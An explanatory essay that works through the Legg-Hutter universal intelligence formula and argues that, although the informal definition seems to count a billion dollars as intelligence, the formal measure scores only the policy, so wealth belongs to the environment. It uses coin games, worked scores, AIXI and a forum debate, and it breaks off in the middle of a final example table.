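# Does the Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence count money and power as intelligence?

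## The question and the ideas it needs

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal. By this definition, would a gift of a billion dollars make a person more intelligent?

In ordinary speech, money does not count as intelligence, and a definition that implied it did would seem to define something else, perhaps power. But besides its one-sentence definition, the paper gives a formula, universal intelligence, which combines an agent's expected rewards in every computable environment into a single number. Whether the measure counts money as intelligence depends on how money enters the formula, and the wording of the one-sentence definition is only a rough guide to that.

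The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* asks the question about the billion dollars, and political power raises the same question. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel granted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power.

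### Where the definition comes from

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. In most of them, intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment. It is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

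Many of the definitions in the collection name mental capacities, such as reasoning, memory or abstract thought. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave these out. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, not as any particular set of them, because the capacities an agent needs depend on its tasks and a machine may have some that humans lack. This makes sense for comparing a human with a fly or a chess program, but it also removes the word "mental", the only one that would have excluded money.

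Other definitions in the collection are worded so that possessions don't count as intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes the other parts of that ability, such as money. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, so it depends on how well someone uses a given set of resources. The Legg-Hutter sentence has neither restriction. An earlier version, in Legg and Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), had "general ability", but *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) has only "ability". Keeping "general" would probably not have excluded money, since money is one of the most general aids to achieving goals.

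The collection gives the sentence and refers its readers elsewhere for the mathematics. Someone who reads it alone has to take "ability" in the everyday sense, and in that sense money does add to what a person is able to do. *Universal Intelligence* reaches the same sentence from ten psychologists' definitions and then builds the formula from it, one term at a time. (The history ran partly the other way. The formula descends from an ordering of agents that Hutter had devised earlier to match AIXI, his theoretical optimal agent.)

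Legg and Hutter's case for calling what the formula measures "intelligence" depends on the informal definition being reasonable and on each step from it to the formula being valid. The example of the billion dollars casts doubt on both. If the definition implies that money is intelligence, it is hard to call reasonable, and if the formula does not also imply this, some step between them changed what was being defined. A defender can answer this objection by showing that the paper uses "ability" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, but must then state that sense exactly.

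Philosophers have written about how much a definition's mismatch with ordinary usage should matter. Rudolf Carnap held that a scientific definition replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, and that the replacement should be judged by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these four criteria to six kinds of definition, one of which rests on the relation between agent and environment. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres, which might do well on the other three criteria but fails on similarity because it is about the wrong thing. Carnap did not require a perfect match. The zoologist's concept of fish excludes the whales and seals that the older concept included, and zoology is better for it. So a formula for intelligence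 that gave wealth some small weight could perhaps survive the objection that it departs from ordinary usage, but not one that ranked people largely by wealth.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter explain their framework with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. A correct guess wins the player both coins, worth a dollar in total, while a wrong guess wins nothing and costs nothing.

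The player is the *agent*. The system that produces the coins, tosses them and pays out is the *environment*. The agent sends the environment an *action*, here the guess. The environment sends back an *observation*, here the number of heads, and a *reward*, here zero dollars or one.

Legg and Hutter use reward to represent the agent's goal. Building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal, and nobody can explain a new goal in words to an agent that has no language. So they use reward as an animal trainer does, to show the agent what counts as success. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

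The *history* is the record of everything the agent and environment have exchanged so far, in order. The environment goes first, so with o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions, the history runs o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history that could arise. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's second action is a₂, given the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history.

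One very simple policy is "always guess 1". Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of them have exactly one head, so this policy wins half the time. No policy does better against fair coins. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 wins a quarter of the rounds, and guessing at random wins a third.

This can change if the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one head with probability 2p(1 − p). A guess of 2 is therefore more likely to be right than a guess of 1 when p exceeds 2/3.

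| Guess | Chance of winning, fair coins | Chance of winning, coins that land heads 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |

A better policy starts by guessing 1, counts the heads, and switches to 2 once heads make up clearly more than two thirds of the coins. Against the 80% coins it eventually wins about 64 rounds in a hundred, compared with 32 for "always guess 1", and against fair coins it loses very little. The agent is still following the same policy after it switches, because the policy set a guess for every possible count before the first toss.

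Within this framework, the agent is its policy. Legg and Hutter let anything produce the actions, including a program, an incomputable function or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The everyday notion of an agent includes much more, such as a body, a job and money. The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from rewards. In slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto warn that an agent in this sense is not like a whole animal or robot. They treat even the computation of the reward as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

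### Belonging to the state of the world

The *state of the world* is the condition of the environment at a given moment. In the lecture slides *The Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020), the agent receives some representation of the current state and picks an action. One step later it gets a reward and enters a new state. Legg and Hutter have no separate symbol for the state. Their μ responds to the whole history, which serves the same purpose because μ already contains the starting situation and the history records what has passed between agent and environment since.

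The original coin game has almost no state, because each toss is independent of the last and a player's winnings don't affect later rounds. A small rule change adds state. Suppose a player with at least $10 may name two numbers and wins if either is right, while only the first number counts for a poorer player. With fair coins, a player who follows the policy "always name 1, then 0" wins three rounds in four if they start with $10. If they start with nothing, they win half the rounds until they have $10, which takes about twenty rounds.

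These two players follow the same policy and send the same actions. Their money is part of the environment, because it changes what those actions bring about. Strictly speaking, the players face different environments, since one μ starts with $10 in the purse and the other starts with an empty purse. In general, a property belongs to the state of the world if it is part of μ, the rule for what follows from an action, and to the agent if it is part of π, the rule for which action to take.

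### Skill, external resources and internal endowments

The question about the billion dollars does not distinguish between three ways of being better at reaching goals. Suppose three people have to cross a city to catch a train. Anna has never been there, but she studies the bus map and works out that two short rides will be quicker than the direct line. Her advantage is skill at choosing actions. Ben has money for a taxi. Money is an *external resource*, something useful that is part of the state of the world. Tools and allies are also external resources, and so is the political office in Patel's example, which depends on other people's willingness to obey its holder. Carla knows a short cut because she learned the street plan years ago. Her knowledge is an *internal endowment*, something useful that is part of the policy or of whatever computes the policy. Memory and computing power are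 also internal endowments.

All three catch the train, and "ability to achieve goals" describes each of them equally well.

We can tell the cases apart by imagining that the person loses the advantage and checking whether their policy changes. If a pickpocket takes Ben's taxi fare, his policy stays the same. He will act differently once he finds his pocket empty, but his policy already specified what he would do after that history. If Carla forgets the street plan, her policy changes, because she now turns the other way at the same corner after the same history.

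The same information can be an external resource or an internal endowment, depending on whether someone carries a street plan in their pocket or has memorized it. Legg and Hutter raise a similar issue when they discuss a psychologist's 1921 definition of intelligence, "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and ask whether it would make a library intelligent. They answer that knowledge is not enough and that the agent must also be able to use it for some purpose.

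Legg and Hutter also remark that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence, so informally they want to separate Anna's kind of advantage from Carla's. Their framework may not allow this, because it has one symbol for the agent and one for the environment, but none for the parts of an agent.

Calling something a "resource" does not settle whether it is internal or external either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), an essay on whether economics can help to measure intelligence, proposed that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. By this definition, money and processor time are both resources, though processor time counts as internal here. A street plan is not a resource, whether internal or external, because consulting it does not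 use it up.

It is not always obvious whether an advantage belongs to the agent or to the world the agent acts on. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* lists physical strength and charisma next to wealth, but a person's strength is hard to place on either side. Advantages can also turn into one another. Someone who spends a gift of money on years of lessons may well end up with a better policy, though the money improves it only by paying for the lessons.

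The informal definition doesn't settle which of these advantages count as intelligence, because each is an ability in the everyday sense. The formula is more definite. A reader who knows how policies and environments enter it, and how much weight each environment gets, should be able to tell whether the measure counts any advantage an agent has, from a bank balance to a faster processor.

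## Scoring an agent across every computable environment

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the reward it can expect to collect in each environment in a very large class. More complex environments get smaller weights. Each part of this definition involves a choice about what should count as intelligence, and Legg and Hutter give a reason for each.

### Which environments count

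The agent picks its actions from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. An observation and its reward form a *perception*, for example "warm" with a reward of 1 or "cold" with a reward of 0. To compare agents, we must fix one set of actions and one set of perceptions for all of them. A policy whose only actions are "left" and "right" has no defined value in an environment that requires chess moves. Fixing the sets loses little generality, because a long enough string of lefts and rights can encode any message.

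The informal definition covers a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter want the widest range that makes sense. The set of all rules that assign probabilities to the next perception is too wide. It is uncountably infinite, so most of its members have no finite description. Nobody could run such an environment on a computer to test an agent, and most of them would have no structure for an agent to learn.

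So Legg and Hutter include only *computable* environments, the ones whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign each toss of a fair coin a one in two chance of landing heads, even though no program can predict the tosses. The restriction doesn't seem to exclude the real world, since a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities in every known law of physics.

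Because rewards are part of the environment, a maze with the prize in one corner is a different environment from the same maze with the prize in another. The class therefore covers a wide range of goals as well as worlds.

### Why the total reward cannot exceed 1

If we score an agent in a single environment by adding up its rewards, which of two agents scores higher can depend on when we stop counting. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.5 in every cycle, where a cycle is one exchange with the environment. The other explores for 90 cycles, earning 0.1 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. If we never stop counting, both totals are infinite.

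Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by *discounting*, which means multiplying a reward i cycles ahead by γⁱ, for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away counts for less than 1% of its original value, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The choice of γ would also become part of the definition of intelligence.

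Legg and Hutter drop discounting and instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. The Two Coins Game doesn't qualify, because it pays a dollar for each correct guess forever. Many changes would fix this. For example, the game could pay 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Or it could pay 1/1000 for a correct guess in each of the first thousand rounds and nothing after that.

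These two versions favour different players. Suppose the coins land heads 80% of the time, and one player always guesses 1 while another counts heads and eventually switches to guessing 2. In the first version, half the reward depends on the first guess, so almost none is left by the time the second player notices the bias, and both players can expect about 0.32. In the second version, the player who switches ends up close to 0.64, while the other still gets 0.32.

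The class includes both versions as separate environments. How much early rewards matter therefore depends on the environment, and Legg points out that the class contains every possible preference between early and late reward.

One might object to the limit on reward because the real world puts no limit on how much good can happen to someone. Legg and Hutter reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not something the universe provides. In humans, this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. They grant that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, with the limit on reward built into it, but they fold this system into the environment for simplicity. This seems to me a fair answer about the limit, though it suggests that they draw the line between agent and environment partly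 for convenience.

### The value of a policy in one environment

With the limit in place, the value of a policy π in an environment μ is simply its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The E stands for "expected value", the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. Alexander and Pedersen spell out the procedure in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. Starting from an empty history, we draw a first perception from the environment's probabilities, then a first action from the policy's, then a second perception given everything so far, and so on. V is the limit of the average total reward as the number of cycles grows. When rewards are never negative, this average never falls as we add cycles, and it can't exceed 1, so the limit always exists.

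The thesis defines value for an agent at any point in an interaction, but the score uses only the value at the first cycle, when the history is empty. Any advantage the agent has at the start must therefore be part of π or part of μ.

### Why the environments need unequal weights

An agent now has one value for each of infinitely many environments. We can't take a plain average of these values, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would make every agent's score zero. So some environments have to count for more than others.

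Many sets of weights would work mathematically. We could list the environments and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, but the score would then depend on the order of the list. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using *Occam's razor*, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

Legg and Hutter's argument starts from the fact that an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, because a great many environments fit the limited history it has seen. A person taking an intelligence test is in the same position when asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the evidence, and we call 10 the intelligent one because the rule behind it is simpler.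 If using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, then a measure of intelligence should give higher scores, on average, to agents that do so.

The words "on average" matter because a sensible choice can turn out badly. In another of the paper's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. In the rigged version, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

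If each note counts as one unit of reward and death ends all reward, saying no in round 13 loses one note in the ordinary game and saves seven in the rigged one. Between these two environments, saying no is worthwhile only if the rigged game has more than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so three extra bits are enough to bring the rigged game's weight below a seventh of the ordinary game's, and a program probably needs more than three bits to specify round 13. So the intelligent player scores higher than the lucky one.

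Some people would prefer to weight environments by difficulty. A complex environment can be easy, however. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a very intricate set of relationships between actions and observations that always pays the full reward, whatever the agent does. This environment is complex because describing it takes a long program, yet an agent that does nothing gets the maximum reward. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex.

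Legg and Hutter weight each world by its complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world, not to solutions. The razor makes a simple world that always gives reward more likely than a complex world that always does, although the two are equally easy. Legg thinks weighting by the complexity of solutions may have some merit, and mentions that some prediction algorithms work well when they weight their component methods by complexity, which is close to weighting solutions. But the universal intelligence measure applies the razor strictly, to worlds only. Under this weighting, the sum includes worlds that give reward whatever the agent does, which add the same amount to every agent's score.

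### Measuring complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has a high complexity because there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself that prints it. Legg gives the example of a program that prints 1s forever, which takes one short line of code. He expects a program that prints the digits of pi to be at least ten times as long.

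To apply this to environments, Legg and Hutter number them in a list that a computer can generate. The complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number of μ. An environment with a larger number isn't necessarily more complex, because some enormous numbers are very easy to specify. Legg's example is 2 to the power of 1,000, which contains much less information than a far smaller number made of 100 random binary digits.

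An environment of complexity K has the weight 2⁻ᴷ. We can think of this as the chance of producing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. A five-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, a six-bit program with probability 1/64. The reference machine, the idealised computer that runs these programs, has the further property that no valid program is the beginning of another one. A single series of flips can therefore never spell out two different programs, and all the weights together add up to no more than 1. (The complexities, and so the weights, do depend on which reference machine we use.)

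### The formula

Putting these steps together gives the universal intelligence of a policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and doesn't stand for "expected" here. Σ means that we add up the terms that follow for every environment μ in E. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the resulting weight of μ.

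V represents the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, and the sum over E represents the "wide range of environments." The weights come from Occam's razor, which the informal definition doesn't mention.

The policy π appears on the right-hand side only inside V. The environments and their weights are the same for every agent, so one agent can score higher than another only by collecting more reward in at least some environments. Υ(π) is also an absolute score, between 0 and 1, that doesn't depend on which other agents exist, unlike an IQ score, which describes how someone compares with other people.

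Legg also interprets Υ(π) as the agent's expected reward from a single lottery draw. The draw picks at most one environment, each with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent gets no reward if the draw picks none.

### Two games worked through

Nobody can write out the whole sum, but two of the paper's environments are simple enough to show how a score adds up. In the paper, the actions are up and down in one environment, and rest and climb in the other, but here both use a and b so that the same policy can act in both.

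In the *alternation game*, the agent earns a reward whenever its latest action differs from the one before. A reward in cycle k is worth 2⁻ᵏ. The environment moves first in each cycle, so the earliest possible reward, for different actions in cycles 1 and 2, arrives in cycle 3. An agent that changes its action every time earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4.

In the *slide game*, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest (action a) or climb (action b). Resting in cycle k earns a reward of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺⁴⁾, while climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down in the next cycle whichever action it takes, and sliding down in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ.

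An agent that always plays action a earns nothing in the alternation game. In the slide game it earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …, or 1/16 in total. An agent that plays b, a, b, a and so on earns the full 1/4 in the alternation game. In the slide game it climbs in cycle 1, slides down in cycle 2 for 1/4, climbs in cycle 3, slides down in cycle 4 for 1/16, and so on, for a total of 1/3, the most any agent can earn in that game.

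The weights depend on the complexities of the two games. Nobody has worked these out, and they would depend on the reference machine, so we use invented figures of 5 bits for the alternation game and 7 bits for the slide game, which give weights of 1/32 and 1/128. The agent that always plays *a* scores 0 × 1/32 + 1/16 × 1/128, about 0.0005. The alternating agent scores 1/4 × 1/32 + 1/3 × 1/128, about 0.0104. The table adds two more policies.

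| Policy | Value in the alternation game | Value in the slide game | Contribution to the score from both games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a | 0 | 1/16 | 0.0005 |
| Always b | 0 | 1/3 | 0.0026 |
| a or b at random | 1/8 | 9/40 | 0.0057 |
| b, a, b, a, … | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.0104 |

"Always b" is a perfect policy for the slide game, since it doesn't matter what the agent does at the top. It still scores below random play, because it earns nothing in the alternation game, which has four times the weight. If we swap the invented complexities, so that the slide game has 5 bits and the alternation game 7, "always b" rises to 0.0104 and random play to only 0.0080, so the order of these two policies depends entirely on the weights. The alternating policy scores highest with either set of weights, but it doesn't learn anything. It would play b, a, b, a in any other environment too, including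 ones that punish it.

(In his thesis Legg lets the agent move first. The first reward in the alternation game then arrives in cycle 2, and perfect alternation earns 1/2 instead of 1/4. The totals for the slide game stay the same.)

### How some simple agents compare

Legg and Hutter use these two games to argue that the score ranks simple agents sensibly. They start with an agent that acts at random. It can't exploit any pattern, however obvious, so they rank it below every agent except those actively trying to do badly.

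The next agent up learns by keeping a table of how much reward has followed each action for each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It can pick up some regularity in many environments, but it fails at the alternation game because its table doesn't include its previous action.

An agent with a two-step memory solves this problem. Its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn that changing its action brings more reward. But it still looks only at the next reward, so in the slide game it rests at the bottom except for an occasional random climb. The last agent in the series also plans two steps ahead, choosing the action that leads to the highest sum of the next two rewards. It therefore accepts a cycle without reward in order to slide down afterwards. According to Legg and Hutter, each agent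 in the series scores higher than the one before.

I find the order plausible, but their argument for it is informal. They say that the more capable agent does better "in general", and it can't do better everywhere. For any two different policies, there is a history at which they first respond differently. One computable environment leads to this history and rewards only the first policy's response, and another leads to it and rewards only the second's. Neither policy does better in both, so every such comparison depends on how the environments are weighted. The longer memory also gives the two-step table many more entries to fill, so the agent with the smaller table may well get more reward in an environment that gives most of its reward early.

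Specialised agents score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very high value in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because a program that specifies chess and an opponent is long. If the program took 500 bits (another invented figure), the weight would be 2 to the power of −500, which has 150 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns in almost every other environment, so its total is very low, and Legg and Hutter rank it below the agent with the simple table.

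In his thesis, Legg imagines an agent that can learn only to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…, and concludes that it would score higher than Deep Blue because its two tasks have such short programs. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but explains that the measure strongly emphasises simple problems, so a system that can't solve them has very little intelligence by this standard, even if it plays chess. He adds that the conflict with intuition arises only for artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros. He also notes that, by this measure, AI research would have gone backwards when it moved from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

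### AIXI and the highest possible score

An agent that knows which environment it is in can search every possible future and choose the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well later. AIXI, the agent with the highest score, does the same search without knowing its environment. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with weight 2⁻ᴷ. After each perception, it shifts weight away from the environments that made that perception unlikely and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across those that remain.

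The formula for Υ uses these weights, and AIXI maximises expected reward under them, so no policy can score higher. (In his thesis, Legg first defines AIXI with discounting, then removes the discounting and restricts AIXI to environments with a total reward of at most 1 to make the match exact.) Legg calls AIXI the most intelligent agent "by construction". The formula was developed from an ordering built to match AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence.

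AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. Legg describes one with two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. An agent built for this environment always takes the right door, but it would always take the wrong one in a second environment where the doors are swapped. AIXI can only guess, like any other agent that hasn't been told which of the two environments it is in.

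Even when mistakes aren't fatal, they can take a long time to correct. In another of Legg's examples, only one of N buttons gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, ten bits are enough to specify the right one, but an agent with no hint has to try them one by one, pressing about 500 wrong buttons on average. Every possible agent incurs losses like these, and AIXI's score already includes them.

### Why nobody can compute the score

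The main difficulty is K. Suppose we have found a 50-bit program that outputs the number of some environment. The environment's complexity is then at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, we would have to rule out every shorter program. We can run them all, and some will stop after printing something else. Others will still be running however long we wait, and any of these might yet print the right number. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Our estimate of K can therefore come down as we find shorter programs, but in general we never know whether it has reached the true value.

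The same problem can make it impossible to tell which environments belong in the sum. An environment might give a reward of 1 immediately and another 1 if a certain program ever stops. It belongs in E only if the program runs forever, and we may have no way of finding out whether it does.

Legg and Hutter don't see this as a fault in a definition. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, roughly one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people apply a limited number of tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal exactly and then look for tests that approximate it.

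In special cases, a score can be worked out exactly. Alexander and Pedersen use a variant of the measure in which rewards run from −1 to 1, so every environment has a mirror image in which gains become losses. They describe an earlier result by Alexander and Hutter, who chose a reference machine on which each environment and its mirror image are equally complex. An agent that ignores its rewards earns opposite amounts in an environment and its mirror image, so the two contributions cancel and its score is exactly 0. All four policies in the table above ignore their rewards, so all four would score 0 in this variant, including the one that did so well in both games.

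Two agents with the same expected reward in every environment have equal scores, whatever the weights are, so we can compare them without any of these calculations.

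## Testing whether a billion dollars raises the score

We can test whether a billion dollars raises an agent's score by comparing two agents that follow the same policy, one with the money and one without. If their expected rewards are the same in every environment, the money makes no difference to the score.

A commenter made an informal version of this argument below *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, the forum post that raised the objection about the billion dollars. After several exchanges, MichaelA, who wrote the post, gave up part of the objection and kept the rest.

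### The exchange about money

The commenter replied to MichaelA that having a billion dollars is "a stateful property", meaning it depends on the state of the world, so the Legg-Hutter measure is right to ignore it. An agent carries only its reasoning abilities into every environment. According to the commenter, the objection confuses power or resources, which determine how well an agent can achieve goals in general in a fixed environment, with intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is the ability to earn high reward in a wide range of environments.

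MichaelA saw two possible arguments in this reply. First, the commenter might mean that intelligence is the only thing that helps in all environments. MichaelA agreed that intelligence might help in more environments than money does, since a billion US dollars would have been no use to anyone before about 1700 and probably won't be after about 3000. But the definition requires only a "wide" range of environments. MichaelA would call the range for a billion dollars wide, because the money would help anyone, in any job and any country, at any time from 1900 to 2020, to achieve most of their goals. Some parts of intelligence are useful in fewer situations. For example, people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence, but knowing when each US president was born and died is useful less often than a billion dollars.

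The commenter might instead mean that intelligence is part of the agent, while wealth is part of the environment. MichaelA didn't dispute this for wealth, but gave strength and charisma as examples that are harder to assign to the environment.

The commenter confirmed that the second argument was the intended one. The measure evaluates learning algorithms, which can be good or bad at adapting to environments, but facts about the body an algorithm controls must be part of the environment's state. "The paper's math automatically captures these facts," the commenter added. MichaelA then granted that the definition works under the modelling assumptions of Legg and Hutter's full paper. But their collection of 71 definitions includes the same sentence without those assumptions, and MichaelA thought that this sentence and others in the collection, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", were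 inadequate by themselves. MichaelA didn't consider this a very important oversight, because people already share an idea of what intelligence is and are unlikely to conclude from such a definition that it includes wealth.

I think MichaelA was right to reject the first argument. How widely money helps is a matter of degree, and if breadth were the test, a currency accepted in more countries and centuries would come closer to being intelligence. But neither MichaelA nor the commenter spelled out how the range from 1900 to 2020 differs from the range in the formula. MichaelA varies the job, the country and the year, while the formula varies the starting balance as well. Its environments include worlds where the agent starts with a billion dollars, worlds where it starts in debt, and worlds that have no money at all. The commenter's phrase "a fixed environment" doesn't quite fit the objection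 either, because MichaelA considers many environments and keeps the billion dollars fixed across them.

### Trying to write the money into the formula

The commenter said that the mathematics takes care of all this but didn't show how. We can check by trying to put the money into the formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Suppose Ben, who had money for a taxi, now has a billion dollars. The money might be part of the situation he starts in, his history, or his policy.

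The starting situation is part of μ, as it was for the two coin players who started with different amounts of money. A world where Ben starts with a billion dollars is therefore a different environment from one where he starts with a taxi fare. If both are computable and neither can give more than 1 in total reward, E already includes both, with weights that depend only on their complexity. Giving Ben the money changes which environment he is in, but it doesn't add an environment to the sum or change a weight.

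The other agents face the same environments. Legg and Hutter point out that fully defining the environment is enough to test an agent in any given way. To test how Ben would manage a billion dollars, a tester includes the money in the environment's definition, so every other agent tested in it also gets a billion dollars.

We can't get round this with an environment that favours Ben personally, such as a bank that opens its vault only for him, because an environment receives only an agent's actions. The bank can recognise Ben only by something he does, such as typing a password, and another agent with the same policy would type the same password. Knowing a password is an advantage that belongs to the policy, but it is knowledge, not money. Having the money arrive later doesn't help either. An environment that hands over a billion dollars in the 50th cycle is one more environment in the sum,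 and it hands the money to every agent that reaches that cycle.

Counting the money as part of Ben's history doesn't raise his score. Suppose he earned his billion over thirty years, so that his history contains every sale and deposit. The formula doesn't use this history, because V is the expected reward from the first cycle, when the history is still empty. V averages over everything that could happen to an agent that acts as Ben does, including the outcomes in which his business fails. If Ben's way of acting tends to make him rich, and being rich tends to bring reward, he gets credit for being good at making money. A double who acted in exactly the same way but went bankrupt through bad luck would get the same credit.

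A lottery shows this with numbers. Suppose that in one environment the agent can buy a ticket in the first cycle, and that the ticket wins one time in a thousand. A winner goes on to collect a total reward of 0.9, and a loser collects 0.1. The value of a policy that buys the ticket is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1008

Two agents who follow this policy each have a value of 0.1008 in this environment, even if one has won and the other has lost. Likewise, in Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, a lucky survivor doesn't count as more intelligent.

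The only remaining place for the money is the policy π, which is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history. A bank balance is neither an action nor a probability, so the policy can't contain one. We can write a policy that orders a private jet in the first cycle, as a billionaire might, but the order fails if the account is empty. Such a policy would probably do worse in most worlds than one that checked its balance first. Ben will act differently once he sees a billion dollars in his account, but his policy already specified how he would act in that case, just as it did for the theft of his taxi fare.

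All of this follows from how V works. V is an average over possible histories, and the probability of each history is a product of factors from μ and factors from π. For a history of two perceptions with one action between them, it is

P(o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) = μ(o₁r₁) × π(a₁ | o₁r₁) × μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁)

A longer history adds more factors of the same two kinds. If two agents have the same policy, all of these factors are the same for both in any given environment. Every history therefore has the same probability for both, so they have the same expected reward in that environment. Since this holds for every environment, the two agents have the same score, however much either of them owns. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds for any other prior too.

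The proof covers agents with the same policy, but people who differ in wealth usually differ in policy too. Someone who grew up rich may have had better teachers. Whether this affects the score depends on when we start the history, which isn't obvious for a person. If Ben's history starts at birth, his education and his earnings are both part of it, and his score depends on neither. But a practical test has to start the history when Ben sits down to take it. What he has learned by then affects how he acts, so it is part of the policy that the test measures. His money isn't part of the policy, because each test environment sets its own starting balance.

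So if Ben spends a gift on years of lessons, the lessons may raise his score when we test him afterwards as a new agent with an empty history, but the money still in his account can't. Legg and Hutter might prefer to leave out the effect of the lessons too. Writing about ordinary intelligence tests, they say that someone may have a great capacity to learn that doesn't show in their knowledge because their education was limited. They add that classing this person as unintelligent would be a mistake if we take the capacity to learn as the defining feature of intelligence.

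### A rich start and a poor start

Money can have no effect on the score even where it matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Anna, who worked out the bus route, is more skilled than Ben, but Ben is rich and Anna is poor. The example uses two worlds that differ only in the agent's starting balance, which is a billion dollars in the rich-start world and nothing in the poor-start world. The rich-start world has a complexity of 10 bits, and so a weight of 1/1024, while the poor-start world has a complexity of 9 bits and a weight of 2/1024. These complexities and the values in the table are invented.

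| Policy | Value with a rich start (weight 1/1024) | Value with a poor start (weight 2/1024) | Contribution to the score from both worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's (skilled) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6/1024 |
| Ben's (unskilled) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7/1024 |

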